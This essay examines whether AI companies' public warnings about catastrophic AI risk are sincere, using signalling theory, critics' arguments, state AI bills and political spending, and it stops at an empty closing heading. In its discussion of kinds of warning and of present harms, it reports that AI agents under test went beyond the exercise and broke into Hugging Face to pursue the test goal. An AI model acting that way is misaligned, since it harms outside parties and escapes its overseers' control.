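# Are AI companies' warnings about their own technology sincere, and what can users' experience say about it?

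## What is in dispute and how a warning can be tested

The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also warn publicly that these models could do serious harm, from cyberattacks to human extinction. The Axios column *Behind the Curtain* of 10 September 2026 described two people who hear those warnings very differently. One is a mid-career manager who uses AI as a search engine and to write better emails, and does not understand the hype. The other is a data scientist at Anthropic who watches new models all day and spends nights and weekends discussing with like-minded people whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humanity.

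These firms, called frontier AI companies, have issued such warnings for years. The argument about the warnings intensified in September 2026, when a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend) and who stayed in his job, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of it within ten years above 10 per cent. Axios reported that politicians of both American parties had taken up the alarm by the next afternoon. Sceptics see the warnings as a sales pitch, a bid for friendly regulation, or a distraction from more immediate harms.

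Both camps use "warning" to mean a public statement that a present or future AI system could cause serious harm. A warning is sincere if the speaker makes it because they believe it, even if they are wrong, and strategic if they make it to gain something from it. A warning can be both sincere and strategic.

### Belief, gain and truth

People who argue about these warnings tend to argue about three questions at once: whether the speaker believes the warning, whether the speaker gains by it, and whether it is true. All three are fair questions, but answering one does not settle the others. SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026), an account of a briefing with three Spanish AI specialists, introduces the subject with all of them: could AI kill us all, what is the evidence, is it just marketing, and is there money behind the calls to slow down?

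Suppose a homeowner is told that her roof will not last the winter. The warning might come from an honest roofer who has looked at the beams, believes what he says and would get the job. It might come from a hustler who also wants the job and says the same at every door without believing it. A retired roofer chatting over the fence might believe it and have nothing to gain, while a call-centre clerk on a flat wage might read it from a script and think it nonsense. Any of them could be right or wrong, since the hustler will sometimes knock at a house that really is falling down, and the honest roofer will sometimes mistake an old stain for a leak. That makes eight combinations of belief, gain and truth, all of them ordinary. The homeowner most needs to know whether the speaker has looked at the beams, and the speaker's belief is useful to her mainly as a clue to that.

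Commentators on the AI warnings hold several of these combinations of views. NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026) reports a talk by Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, who comes close to calling the warnings insincere as well as false. He says the talk of extinction is ridiculous and wins publicity, investors and helpful regulation. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* also treats the danger as a myth from which the industry profits, but adds that the industry now seems to believe it. A critic can therefore think the warnings false and self-serving but still sincere. The newsletter Big Technology says that many people in Silicon Valley are sincere, that the warnings hurt the companies (though they can make a career for an employee who speaks out), and that nobody can quantify the risk of extinction. Astral Codex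 Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, a blog essay from the camp that takes the danger seriously, defends the speakers' sincerity and denies that the alleged plots would make business sense. It says that many debates about AI are hard to resolve but this one is easy, which separates the question of whether the warnings are sincere from whether they are true.

Much of the public dispute rests on faulty inferences, such as that companies can't mean their warnings because they profit, or that the warnings must be true because the companies mean them. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, writes that such warnings "can double as" a pitch, which allows that they may also be honest. The question of who gains applies to reassurance as much as to alarm. Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of deep learning, says he is not worried, and Astral Codex Ten points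 out that he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. This doesn't refute LeCun, and it is exactly as strong an argument as the same remark about an executive who warns.

### Four kinds of warning

The warnings also concern largely unrelated events. Some are about cyberattacks that people can carry out with present systems, and others are about job losses. Others say that people will lose control of AI systems, which would then pursue goals nobody gave them, without anyone being able to stop them. Warnings of extinction go furthest, since extinction would require a loss of control and a good deal more.

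In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) worked together to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. OpenAI was testing the agents, and they attacked a real company in pursuit of the test's goal. The incident is very strong evidence that AI systems can mount cyberattacks. It is also some evidence for loss of control, because the agents went beyond the exercise. It has no bearing on warnings about jobs. Informed people draw opposite lessons from it about extinction. Big Technology describes it as a glimpse of what researchers fear, but insists that the fear remains speculation. Ng sees engineering problems like those that aviation solved by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. He also credits OpenAI and others with taking the security of agents much more seriously than before. He accepts a warning about security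 and rejects one about extinction, and the two positions are consistent.

Some critics are concerned about a different kind of harm. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves. Axios notes that until September, most of the American backlash was about lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. Someone can worry about all of these without worrying about extinction, or vice versa.

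These kinds of warning also differ in how soon anyone can check them. A tester can find out in days or weeks whether a model can break into a given network. Employment figures take years and leave room for dispute about causes. Incidents can show a partial loss of control. No one can check a warning about extinction in time for the result to be useful. A company that proves right or wrong about one of these risks has therefore not been proved right or wrong about the others.

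### How far a piece of evidence should move a listener

Hardly any evidence in this dispute is proof, so the useful question about each item is how much it should shift an opinion. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, a paper on how markets digest information, writes out the rule, which is Bayes' theorem in terms of odds:

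odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

If the evidence is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Milgrom calls such a signal neutral. The hustler's line about the roof is neutral because he says it at every door.

This example compares the claim that a company's leaders believe their warnings with the alternative that they are opportunists. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

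| Evidence | Probability from a believer | Probability from an opportunist | Likelihood ratio | Belief in sincerity, from 50% | Belief in sincerity, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bare warning | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 62% | 15% |
| No warning | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 29% | 4% |
| A sacrifice | 30% | 3% | 10 | 91% | 53% |
| No sacrifice | 70% | 97% | 0.72 | 42% | 7% |

The bare warning has a ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.50, or 1.6. A listener who starts at even odds, 1 to 1, ends at 1.6 to 1, which is a probability of 1.6 ÷ 2.6, or 62 per cent. If the company instead gives up something valuable, for instance by holding back a profitable product, the ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.03, or 10, and the same listener ends at 10 to 1, or 91 per cent. If the company does both, and neither act makes the other more likely among companies of the same sort, the ratios multiply to 16 and the listener reaches 94 per cent.

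In this example, a sacrifice is strong evidence of sincerity even though most believers make none, because opportunists hardly ever make one. The absence of a sacrifice is only mild evidence against sincerity. A warning alone is weak evidence because opportunists have learned to issue warnings too. Silence would change the listener's estimate of sincerity more than a warning does.

The arithmetic so far concerns only sincerity, and the same behaviour is much weaker evidence that the danger is real. Suppose, again for illustration, that 60 per cent of company leaders would believe in the danger if it were real and that 30 per cent would believe in it even if it were not, because of the people they know or the books they read. If the danger is real, then out of 1,000 leaders, 180 of the 600 believers and 12 of the 400 opportunists make the sacrifice, for a total of 192. If it is not, the figures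 are 90 and 21, for a total of 111. The sacrifice therefore has a ratio of 192 ÷ 111, or about 1.7, as evidence of danger, compared with 10 as evidence of sincerity. By the same method, the ratio for the bare warning falls to about 1.15. Even knowing for certain that a leader is sincere would give a ratio of only 60 ÷ 30, or 2. A sceptic can therefore accept the whole argument about motives and still consistently doubt the danger.

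If ten sincere researchers each came to the belief separately, their ratios of 2 would multiply to 1,024, enough to convince nearly anyone, but if nine of them took it from the tenth, the combined ratio would still be 2. Colleagues in one company lie somewhere in between, probably nearer the low end than their number suggests, because they read the same internal results and, according to Axios, some spend their free time discussing the danger with one another. Their alarm does have real information behind it, since the laboratories work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them and have early data from models still in training. Having more people examine that material guards against one person's misreading, but not against misleading material or a shared habit of thought that leads everyone to read it the same way. The same caution applies to sceptics who repeat each other.

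The ratio also shows why years without a catastrophe are weak evidence against a warning like Hubinger's. If his figure is exactly 10 per cent in ten years, a decade without a catastrophe has a probability of 90 per cent on his view and 100 per cent on the view that there is no risk. The ratio is therefore 0.9, and a listener who began at even odds between the two views would still give his a 47 per cent chance of being right. Sceptics may fairly complain that events could hardly discredit such a forecast, but that does not show it is wrong.

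### Cheap talk

Economists have studied for half a century how a listener should interpret a message from someone who knows more and has a stake in the listener's response. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) surveys the field. The answer depends on whether the sender has to give something up to send the message and whether the listener can verify it.

A message that requires nothing of the speaker and that nobody can check is called cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses an example to show that such a message can still be informative. Sally knows her own ability and a firm does not. The firm wants to give her a demanding job if she is able and an easy one if she is not. If Sally also prefers the job that suits her ability, she tells the truth and the firm can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so much better that she wants it whatever her ability, she would claim high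 ability in either case, and the claim carries no information. With the paper's numbers, the firm then gives everyone the easy job, and an able Sally loses out even though she told the truth. A company with a true warning is in the same position if its rivals would issue that warning falsely.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the case between these extremes, in which speaker and listener agree in part. Both want a stronger response to a greater danger, but the speaker always wants a somewhat stronger response than the listener does. Precise statements then become useless, because the speaker would inflate any figure and the listener would discount it, but crude statements can still be informative.

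In a standard version of the model, the true danger lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the public's response and the response that side wants, and the company wants the public to respond as if the danger were 0.1 higher than it is. At most two messages can then be credible: "mild" for dangers below 0.3 and "grave" for those above. The public responds to each with the average of its range, 0.15 or 0.65. A company that sees a danger of exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it is indifferent between the messages. It prefers "mild" when the danger is lower and "grave" when it is higher. If the company's bias is only 0.02, up to five grades of warning can be credible. If the bias is 0.25 or more, the public can learn nothing about the danger from any message.

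If the company instead wants the public to respond 0.1 too weakly, the dividing line moves to 0.7, and "grave" stands for an average danger of 0.85 instead of 0.65. The same word indicates greater danger when the speaker would rather not say it. So whether warnings help or hurt the companies matters even to someone who has given up on judging executives' sincerity. If Ng is right about publicity and investors, a company's alarm deserves less weight. If Big Technology is right that the alarm invites pauses in data-centre construction and damages the companies' plans to sell shares, it may deserve extra weight. A public warning reaches investors and legislators at once, and a company may well want to impress the investors and keep the legislators calm, so the direction of its bias is in doubt.

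The theory has weaknesses. It always allows an outcome in which nobody listens, so the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof, and the theorem stands. The theory also assumes that speakers lie whenever lying is to their advantage. Farrell and Rabin remark that real people seem to lie less than that, so the model probably understates how much plain speech can convey.

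### Costly signals

When a claim is too easy to make to be convincing, a speaker can back it with actions. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how employers could learn about a worker's ability from schooling even if it taught nothing useful. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others 2, and employers pay 2 to anyone with a certain amount of schooling and 1 to everyone else. A unit of schooling costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones a half, counting effort and time as well as fees. If employers require less than 1 unit, everyone gets the schooling, so employers can't use it to tell workers apart. If they require more than 2, nobody gets it. Between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers find it worthwhile, so employers can identify them by their schooling.

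The act is informative because one type loses more by it than the other, not merely because it is expensive. The same reasoning applies to companies as to workers. A company that thinks its new model is dangerous gives up sales by holding it back, but it also avoids a disaster that it expects. An opportunist sees only the lost sales, so it loses more by delaying, which makes the delay informative. A delay that earns admiring headlines and loses few customers does an opportunist very little harm and should persuade nobody. Nor should a safety policy that every company publishes because every company needs one. Sobel's survey calls this a pooling equilibrium, in which all types send the same signal and the listener learns nothing from it.

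When people are told that AI could become vastly more powerful, Axios observes, they often ask why the companies are racing to build it. By Spence's upper limit, even a sincere company would refuse a large enough sacrifice, such as closing down, particularly if it thought less careful rivals would carry on. Its refusal is therefore weak evidence of insincerity. But someone who really expects a one-in-ten chance of extinction should be willing to make very large sacrifices, so the objection keeps some of its force.

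Spence also notes that a worker need not think of himself as signalling when he goes to school. By the same logic, a company that delays a product for safety reveals something even if it had no audience in mind. Spence was writing about people who seldom enter a market, and he adds that more prominent participants have a reputation to lose, which can take the place of a signalling cost. AI companies speak publicly all the time, so a false warning can damage their credibility later if somebody can tell it was false. That is feasible for a claim about next month's cyberattacks and close to impossible for one about extinction.

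### Verifiable disclosure

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers a seller who may keep quiet but cannot lie, because the buyer can check any statement after the sale. The seller has boxes that hold up to 100 apples, and he knows how many are in each. If he says a box has "at least six", the buyer should conclude that it has exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, the buyer should expect an empty box. Sellers foresee this, so they disclose everything. Milgrom reached the same result the same year and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

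Under this rule, listeners presume that if an AI company wants to alarm them, any evidence it could show but doesn't is weaker than it hints. If the company wants to reassure them instead, they presume that whatever it withholds about its model's behaviour is probably worse than what it publishes. Unlike talk and sacrifice, checked evidence also bears directly on whether the warning is true, so listeners don't need to judge the speaker's sincerity.

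Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anybody can measure, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to test. A statement that a model found a particular flaw in a particular program is like the diamond's weight, while a statement that AI may end humanity this decade is closer to the boast, however sincere the speaker is. Much of what companies publish falls in between, where lying is possible but has some downside for the company. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the two extremes of a continuum.

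The presumption against silence also depends on three conditions that AI companies often fail to meet. First, the listener must know that the speaker has the information. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that the reasoning in the apple-box example fails when the listener is unsure of this, and outsiders seldom know which tests a laboratory has run. Second, the speaker must have no innocent reason for withholding the information, but a responsible company would keep the details of a working cyberattack to itself. Third, the listener must be able to take everything in. In a variant where the buyer can absorb only a few facts, Milgrom finds that the salesman picks the most favourable ones. This fairly describes a product demonstration and might describe a frightening anecdote just as well.

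Even a company that cooperates fully can prove only that its model has at least a certain level of ability. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can show by playing that she has at least a certain level of skill, but cannot prove that she plays no better, because she may be holding back. A company can likewise show that its model can break into a network by letting it do so in front of witnesses, but it has no comparable way to show that the model couldn't do something more harmful.

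## Arguments that warnings serve the companies' interests

How much weight a company's warning deserves depends partly on what the company gains from it, and critics have described several different gains. Warnings may make the product look powerful, bring in rules that hurt competitors, or draw attention away from harm the companies already do. Critics may also promote the companies without anyone planning it, by repeating inflated claims in a disapproving tone. Articles on the subject tend to treat these arguments as one, although they imply different and sometimes opposite conduct by the companies.

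### Danger as an advertisement

Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, makes the commercial case well. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. He argues that such valuations require a very powerful product, and a technology that could end the human species would be one. Customers can then conclude that software this powerful can also handle routine office work such as email. Serazio says the warnings have this effect whether or not anyone intends it. He also notes that researchers and executives signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a halt to the development of more powerful models, and that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed. Paris Marx makes much the same charge against the companies.

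Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that artificial general intelligence, a system that could do any intellectual task a person can, is the subject of "deep hype". He coins this term for promises about a future so distant and vague that nobody can check them. Ordinary hype fades when the product arrives and disappoints people, but deep hype sustains attention and investment for much longer. He also argues that investors who back projects that claim to protect humanity can present a risky bet as a moral duty. The paper is a theoretical interpretation of statements by industry leaders and does not measure their effect on investment.

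Executives also make this accusation against each other. In 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" after it withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the general public. The accusation applies about as well to Altman, who in 2023 signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A rival's complaint is poor evidence about Anthropic's motives, but it suggests that Altman, who has long experience selling AI, thinks fear can help sell it.

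If danger sells, AI companies should feature it in their advertising, but Serazio's own research counts against this. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. In the commercials he describes, AI organizes a book club, writes a child's fan letter or takes care of a eulogy. The advertisers evidently think households want something helpful and homey. Any advertising value in danger must lie mainly with other audiences, such as investors and large business customers.

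If companies use warnings about AI to attract investors, the warnings would probably appear in the documents they write for investors. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched 539 annual reports, ethics statements and similar documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. The sample included the top 100 companies by market value and another 100 chosen at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The paper estimates that 62 per cent of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledged none of these risks, with a margin of about eight percentage points either way. Among the top 100, 32 per cent acknowledged none. Four of the top 100 acknowledged that AI systems might acquire dangerous capabilities, and two acknowledged misalignment, which means AI acting against the goals of the people it should serve.

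Annual reports routinely list things that could go wrong, so a company that thought AI danger impressed shareholders could easily have mentioned it there. But OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares, so the study's sample leaves out the two companies whose warnings are most disputed. Most of the companies in the sample do not develop general-purpose AI. The result is evidence against the idea that big business in general has found alarm about AI profitable, but it provides little evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic.

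Investors also reacted badly when they heard the warnings directly. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that AI-related shares fell worldwide on 14 September, after leaders of some of the largest companies called for slower development. One day's prices are weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to the prospect of slower growth rather than to the danger itself. But people who hear about the danger tend to ask for a slowdown. Alex Kantrowitz, who writes Big Technology, uses that connection to answer the cynics, concluding that if warnings that invite pauses are marketing, they are a massive failure.

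His reply is a good argument against the idea that somebody planned the alarm of September 2026, but it is weaker when applied to the milder warnings of earlier years, when no legislature was close to halting anything. Those warnings may have been intended as marketing even if they failed at it.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) offer a simpler explanation for the order of events that Serazio describes. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, nearly octupled from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT had just appeared and could have caused both the investment and the worry. They find no evidence that talk of extinction brought in money. Nobody seems to have tested this properly, for instance by asking investors what persuaded them.

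The advertising argument also explains some warnings better than others. A claim that a model finds software flaws faster than human experts advertises the model as well as warning about it, and a security firm might buy the model because of it. A claim that the developer may lose control of its models implies that a product such as an email assistant may not do what customers ask, which gives them a reason not to buy it. Advertising is therefore a plausible motive for warnings about cyberattacks and a much weaker one for warnings about loss of control, except perhaps when the audience is an investor who cares only about the potential returns.

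### Fear as a route to favourable rules

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance behind laws that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers favoured them because they removed the legal competition for a day. The Baptists supplied arguments that a politician could repeat in public, and the bootleggers supplied money. Yandle thought regulation tends to last when it has both kinds of support, and he did not suggest that the Baptists were pretending.

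The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the image to AI in 2023, with believers in doom as the Baptists and AI executives as the bootleggers. The same year, Andrew Ng said that large companies were stirring up fear of extinction to bring in rules that would burden open-source competitors, who publish their models for anyone to use. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for such rules. In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of what the industry was building. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which rules are shaped to serve the firms they are meant to restrain.

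The comparison with bootleggers is flawed because bootleggers already operated outside the law, so they could support Sunday closing wholeheartedly without being bound by it. An AI company that asks for regulation is more like a licensed tavern asking for shorter hours, since it gains only if its rivals lose more than it does. If the capture argument is right, companies will support rules that burden others more and resist rules that mainly burden themselves.

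Critics need to specify which kind of lobbying they would expect from a self-interested company. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that hype about AGI makes regulation look obsolete, while Ng and Sacks argue that fear of AI is a means of getting regulation. Either may be right about a particular company. But if a critic counts lobbying for a law and lobbying against it equally as signs of self-interest, then neither is evidence of it.

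### Which laws the companies supported

OpenAI and Anthropic have taken positions on several American state bills about catastrophic risk, and the positions differ.

| Bill | Main content | OpenAI | Anthropic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Safety plans, the ability to shut a model down, liability for catastrophic harm | Opposed it | Asked for weaker terms, then leaned in favour | The governor vetoed it |
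| California SB 53 (2025) | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European schemes | Supported it | Became law |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Protection for developers from liability for catastrophes | Supported it | Opposed it | Experts expected it to fail |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Safety frameworks, incident reports, yearly outside audits | Supported it | Supported it | Became law |
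| Massachusetts proposal (2026) | Outside evaluation of catastrophic risk every four months | Warned of confusion | Split from OpenAI and Google | The state Senate passed an AI safety package in July |

SB 1047 does not fit the simple capture argument well. OpenAI had the best-known product in the field in 2024 and as much reason as anyone to want barriers to new competitors, yet it opposed the bill. Anthropic asked legislators to drop a planned state oversight body and to limit penalties in cases where no harm had yet occurred. After getting much of what it wanted, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. Swoboda and colleagues recount that he was concerned about the burden on California's AI companies and objected that the bill ignored smaller, specialized models that might prove just as disruptive.

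SB 3444 is the clearest case of a company seeking something for itself. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that the bill would have protected developers from liability when their AI caused death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection extended to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A developer would have qualified if it had published a safety plan and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who helps states draft stricter liability bills, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in return for very little.

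OpenAI's support for SB 3444 reflects badly on its public spirit, but it is not a sign that the company privately thinks catastrophe impossible, since a company that thought so would have had less reason to ask for protection. Anthropic opposed the bill even though it would have protected Anthropic too, and instead supported SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. This is some evidence of good faith, but it is weaker because the experts Munis consulted thought SB 3444 was unlikely to pass anyway, so Anthropic probably gave up little by opposing it.

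The capture argument is most plausible for SB 315. Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* that both companies endorsed the bill before the Illinois legislature passed it in May 2026. A news article reposted on the discussion site SoylentNews suggests that the big firms may benefit from requirements that they can easily meet and smaller firms can't. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, similarly complained that audits are expensive for companies with few or no lawyers.

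However, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the audit duty applies only to developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) describes that threshold as tailored to capture only the largest companies. A startup would therefore not have to pay for an audit until it had grown past the threshold.

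A narrower version of the capture argument is still plausible, in which the law gives Anthropic an advantage over other large developers. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state government relations for Anthropic, said the law mirrors testing that leading firms already do voluntarily and sets a baseline for every leading developer. Complying costs little for a company that already meets the baseline and more for a large rival that tests less. Anthropic could benefit from this difference and also sincerely want its rivals to test more.

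Anthropic also influenced the law's details. The radio station Rewind 93.5 reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Republican senators, a state agency and the safety group Secure AI. The amendments clarified who may act as an auditor, what an audit must include and how to protect proprietary information. Another amendment made clear that the law gives private citizens no right to sue, though the station does not link that change to Anthropic.

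Much of the rest of the industry fought the bill. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* lists three trade groups that opposed it, including the Chamber of Progress, which counts Google and Apple as members. New York's legislature had earlier passed a similar audit requirement in its RAISE Act, but the provision was dropped after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. The industry has usually lobbied for fewer obligations. If the warnings were a joint scheme to obtain regulation, most of the companies supposedly involved were working against it.

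OpenAI says it supports state AI safety laws because it wants uniform rules. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the company backs nearly identical state laws as a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". This is an ordinary commercial interest, since one set of rules is cheaper to follow than fifty. It also explains why OpenAI objected when Massachusetts legislators wanted to go beyond the Illinois standard, as Ryan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported the division among the companies. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026) announced the passage of guardrails against AI catastrophes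 on 23 July, as part of a larger economic package.

The same interest in uniformity could lead a company to welcome a weak federal law if it cancelled stricter state ones. Reuters reports that in September 2026 senators were discussing a bill that would let the federal government demand proof of reasonable precautions, and would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. A sceptic who expects capture would want to know which state laws such a bill would displace.

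### Where the political money went

The AI industry divided even more sharply over the 2026 congressional elections. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes Leading the Future, a political committee that favoured a single national approach and lighter regulation. Its early donors included Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its strategists planned advertisements about jobs and immigration that need not mention AI, which would be a strange choice if the industry thought fear of AI worked in its favour. Anthropic pledged $20 million to a rival group, Public First, which supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later put the rival group's total at $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

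Leading the Future and Public First took opposite sides in a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, the architect of the RAISE Act, was a candidate. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost. Brockman, who had already given Leading the Future $25 million, then dropped a plan to give it another $25 million after many OpenAI employees protested. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* puts the total political giving of Brockman and his wife at $50 million, most of it to Republican campaigns.

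Brockman donated his own money, not OpenAI's, but his donations are hard to reconcile with the theory that OpenAI's leaders warn of catastrophe in order to be regulated. They fit better with the suspicion that the warnings do not guide how the leaders spend their money. Anthropic's spending matches what it says, which makes the company more credible than words alone would. But a company that wanted regulatory capture would also fund candidates who favour regulation, so the spending does little to show whether Anthropic is sincere or calculating. Its support for rules that bind Anthropic itself is more informative.

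### Distant catastrophe and present harm

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that talk of doom and paradise are both ways of selling AI, and that they distract people from discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of workers. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, emphasizes the concentration of power in a few companies. El Louadi (2025) builds on her view in *Humanity in the Age of AI* and lists the consequences: governments spend effort on rules for machines that do not exist, the dominant firms pose as the only credible guardians and so escape antitrust and privacy law, and the public accepts present harms as the price of averting an apocalypse.

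Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into premises and test each one. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, companies steering public discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for future systems. The second is that these effects distract people from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract people from present harms.

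They agree that the executives are prominent but attribute this to money and power the executives already had. They add that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, typically played risks down. They also find little sign that AI companies consistently talk publicly about the distant future. Google's chief executive publicly called biased results from an image generator unacceptable, and the company took the feature offline. OpenAI whistleblowers complained that the company had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from reporting safety risks to regulators, which would be odd if the company wanted the public to hear about those risks. They also point out that Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk.

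They also question whether more attention to one danger must mean less for another. Searches for AI ethics and funding for ethics organizations held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased. They conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", but concede that some distraction is possible. For example, cleaning training data may reduce bias but do nothing about extinction, so a regulator with a limited budget may have to choose between the two.

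The analysis is logically careful, but its evidence is thinner. Steady interest in AI ethics does not rule out distraction, because interest might have grown faster without it. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The examples also come mostly from 2023 and 2024, and the point about legislation is out of date. Politicians have since turned towards catastrophic risks, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at such risks from the largest models.

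Present harms remained a political issue despite the warnings about extinction. SB 315 was one of eight bills in an Illinois package, according to Shaw Local, and Illinois had banned AI therapy the year before. In the elections of November 2026, two months after the alarm about extinction, forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, NDTV Profit reports. The election debate also widened from data centres to include inequality and broad dangers to society. This is roughly the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts, although it is impossible to tell from an election what voters would have cared about without the alarm.

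Saeri and colleagues provide more direct evidence of which risks the big developers prefer to discuss. If a company wanted to hide present harms behind future ones, it should say little about bias and much more about AI escaping human control. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, a group that includes Alphabet and Meta, 11 acknowledged the risk of discrimination in their corporate documents and only 2 acknowledged misalignment. These documents do not suggest that the companies are hiding present harms, though the companies may take a different line in speeches and interviews.

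The same study gives Whittaker some support on a different point. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI, or the possibility that competition might lead developers to neglect safety. Experts in a companion survey ranked both risks among the most severe, and both implicate the companies. These omissions suggest that companies avoid awkward subjects, but the companies are not using talk of doom to draw attention away from them, since they hardly mention doom in these documents either.

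Harms that seem distant can become present ones. El Louadi writes that nobody had observed AI systems acting strategically on their own by November 2025. By the following summer, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face in pursuit of a test goal. People who worry about loss of control can now cite an event with a real victim, so not every such worry can be dismissed as a distraction from present harms.

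### Critics who spread the inflation themselves

In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel gave the name "criti-hype" to criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology but presents its supposed powers as harmful. For example, a company says its software can read and steer people's minds, and a critic warns of mind control without asking whether the software works. The company then gets more publicity from an apparent opponent. Vinsel also borrowed the phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have, because the technology would first have to work as advertised. Criticism can promote a technology in this way without any scheme or insincerity, so evidence that a speaker is honest does not rebut the argument.

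The criti-hype argument predicts that alarm will follow the companies' own announcements and rest on claims that nobody else has checked. The debate over SB 315 partly fits. Scott Wisor of Secure AI testified that three leading companies had reported, in their own safety evaluations, that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Shaw Local's report on the bill described Mythos as so powerful that Anthropic said it could not release it. Legislators and readers were both relying on the companies' word. But this is criti-hype only if the claims are inflated, and accurate claims would have spread in the same way. Outside tests can settle whether the claims are inflated, so this is the easiest of the four arguments to confirm or refute.

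Critics who dismiss extinction can also rely on forecasts that make the industry look as powerful as any warning does. El Louadi contrasts speculative dangers with observable ones, but his main example of an observable harm, "300M+ jobs at risk", is a forecast about how capable AI will become, since people still have those jobs.

### The interests of those who deny the danger

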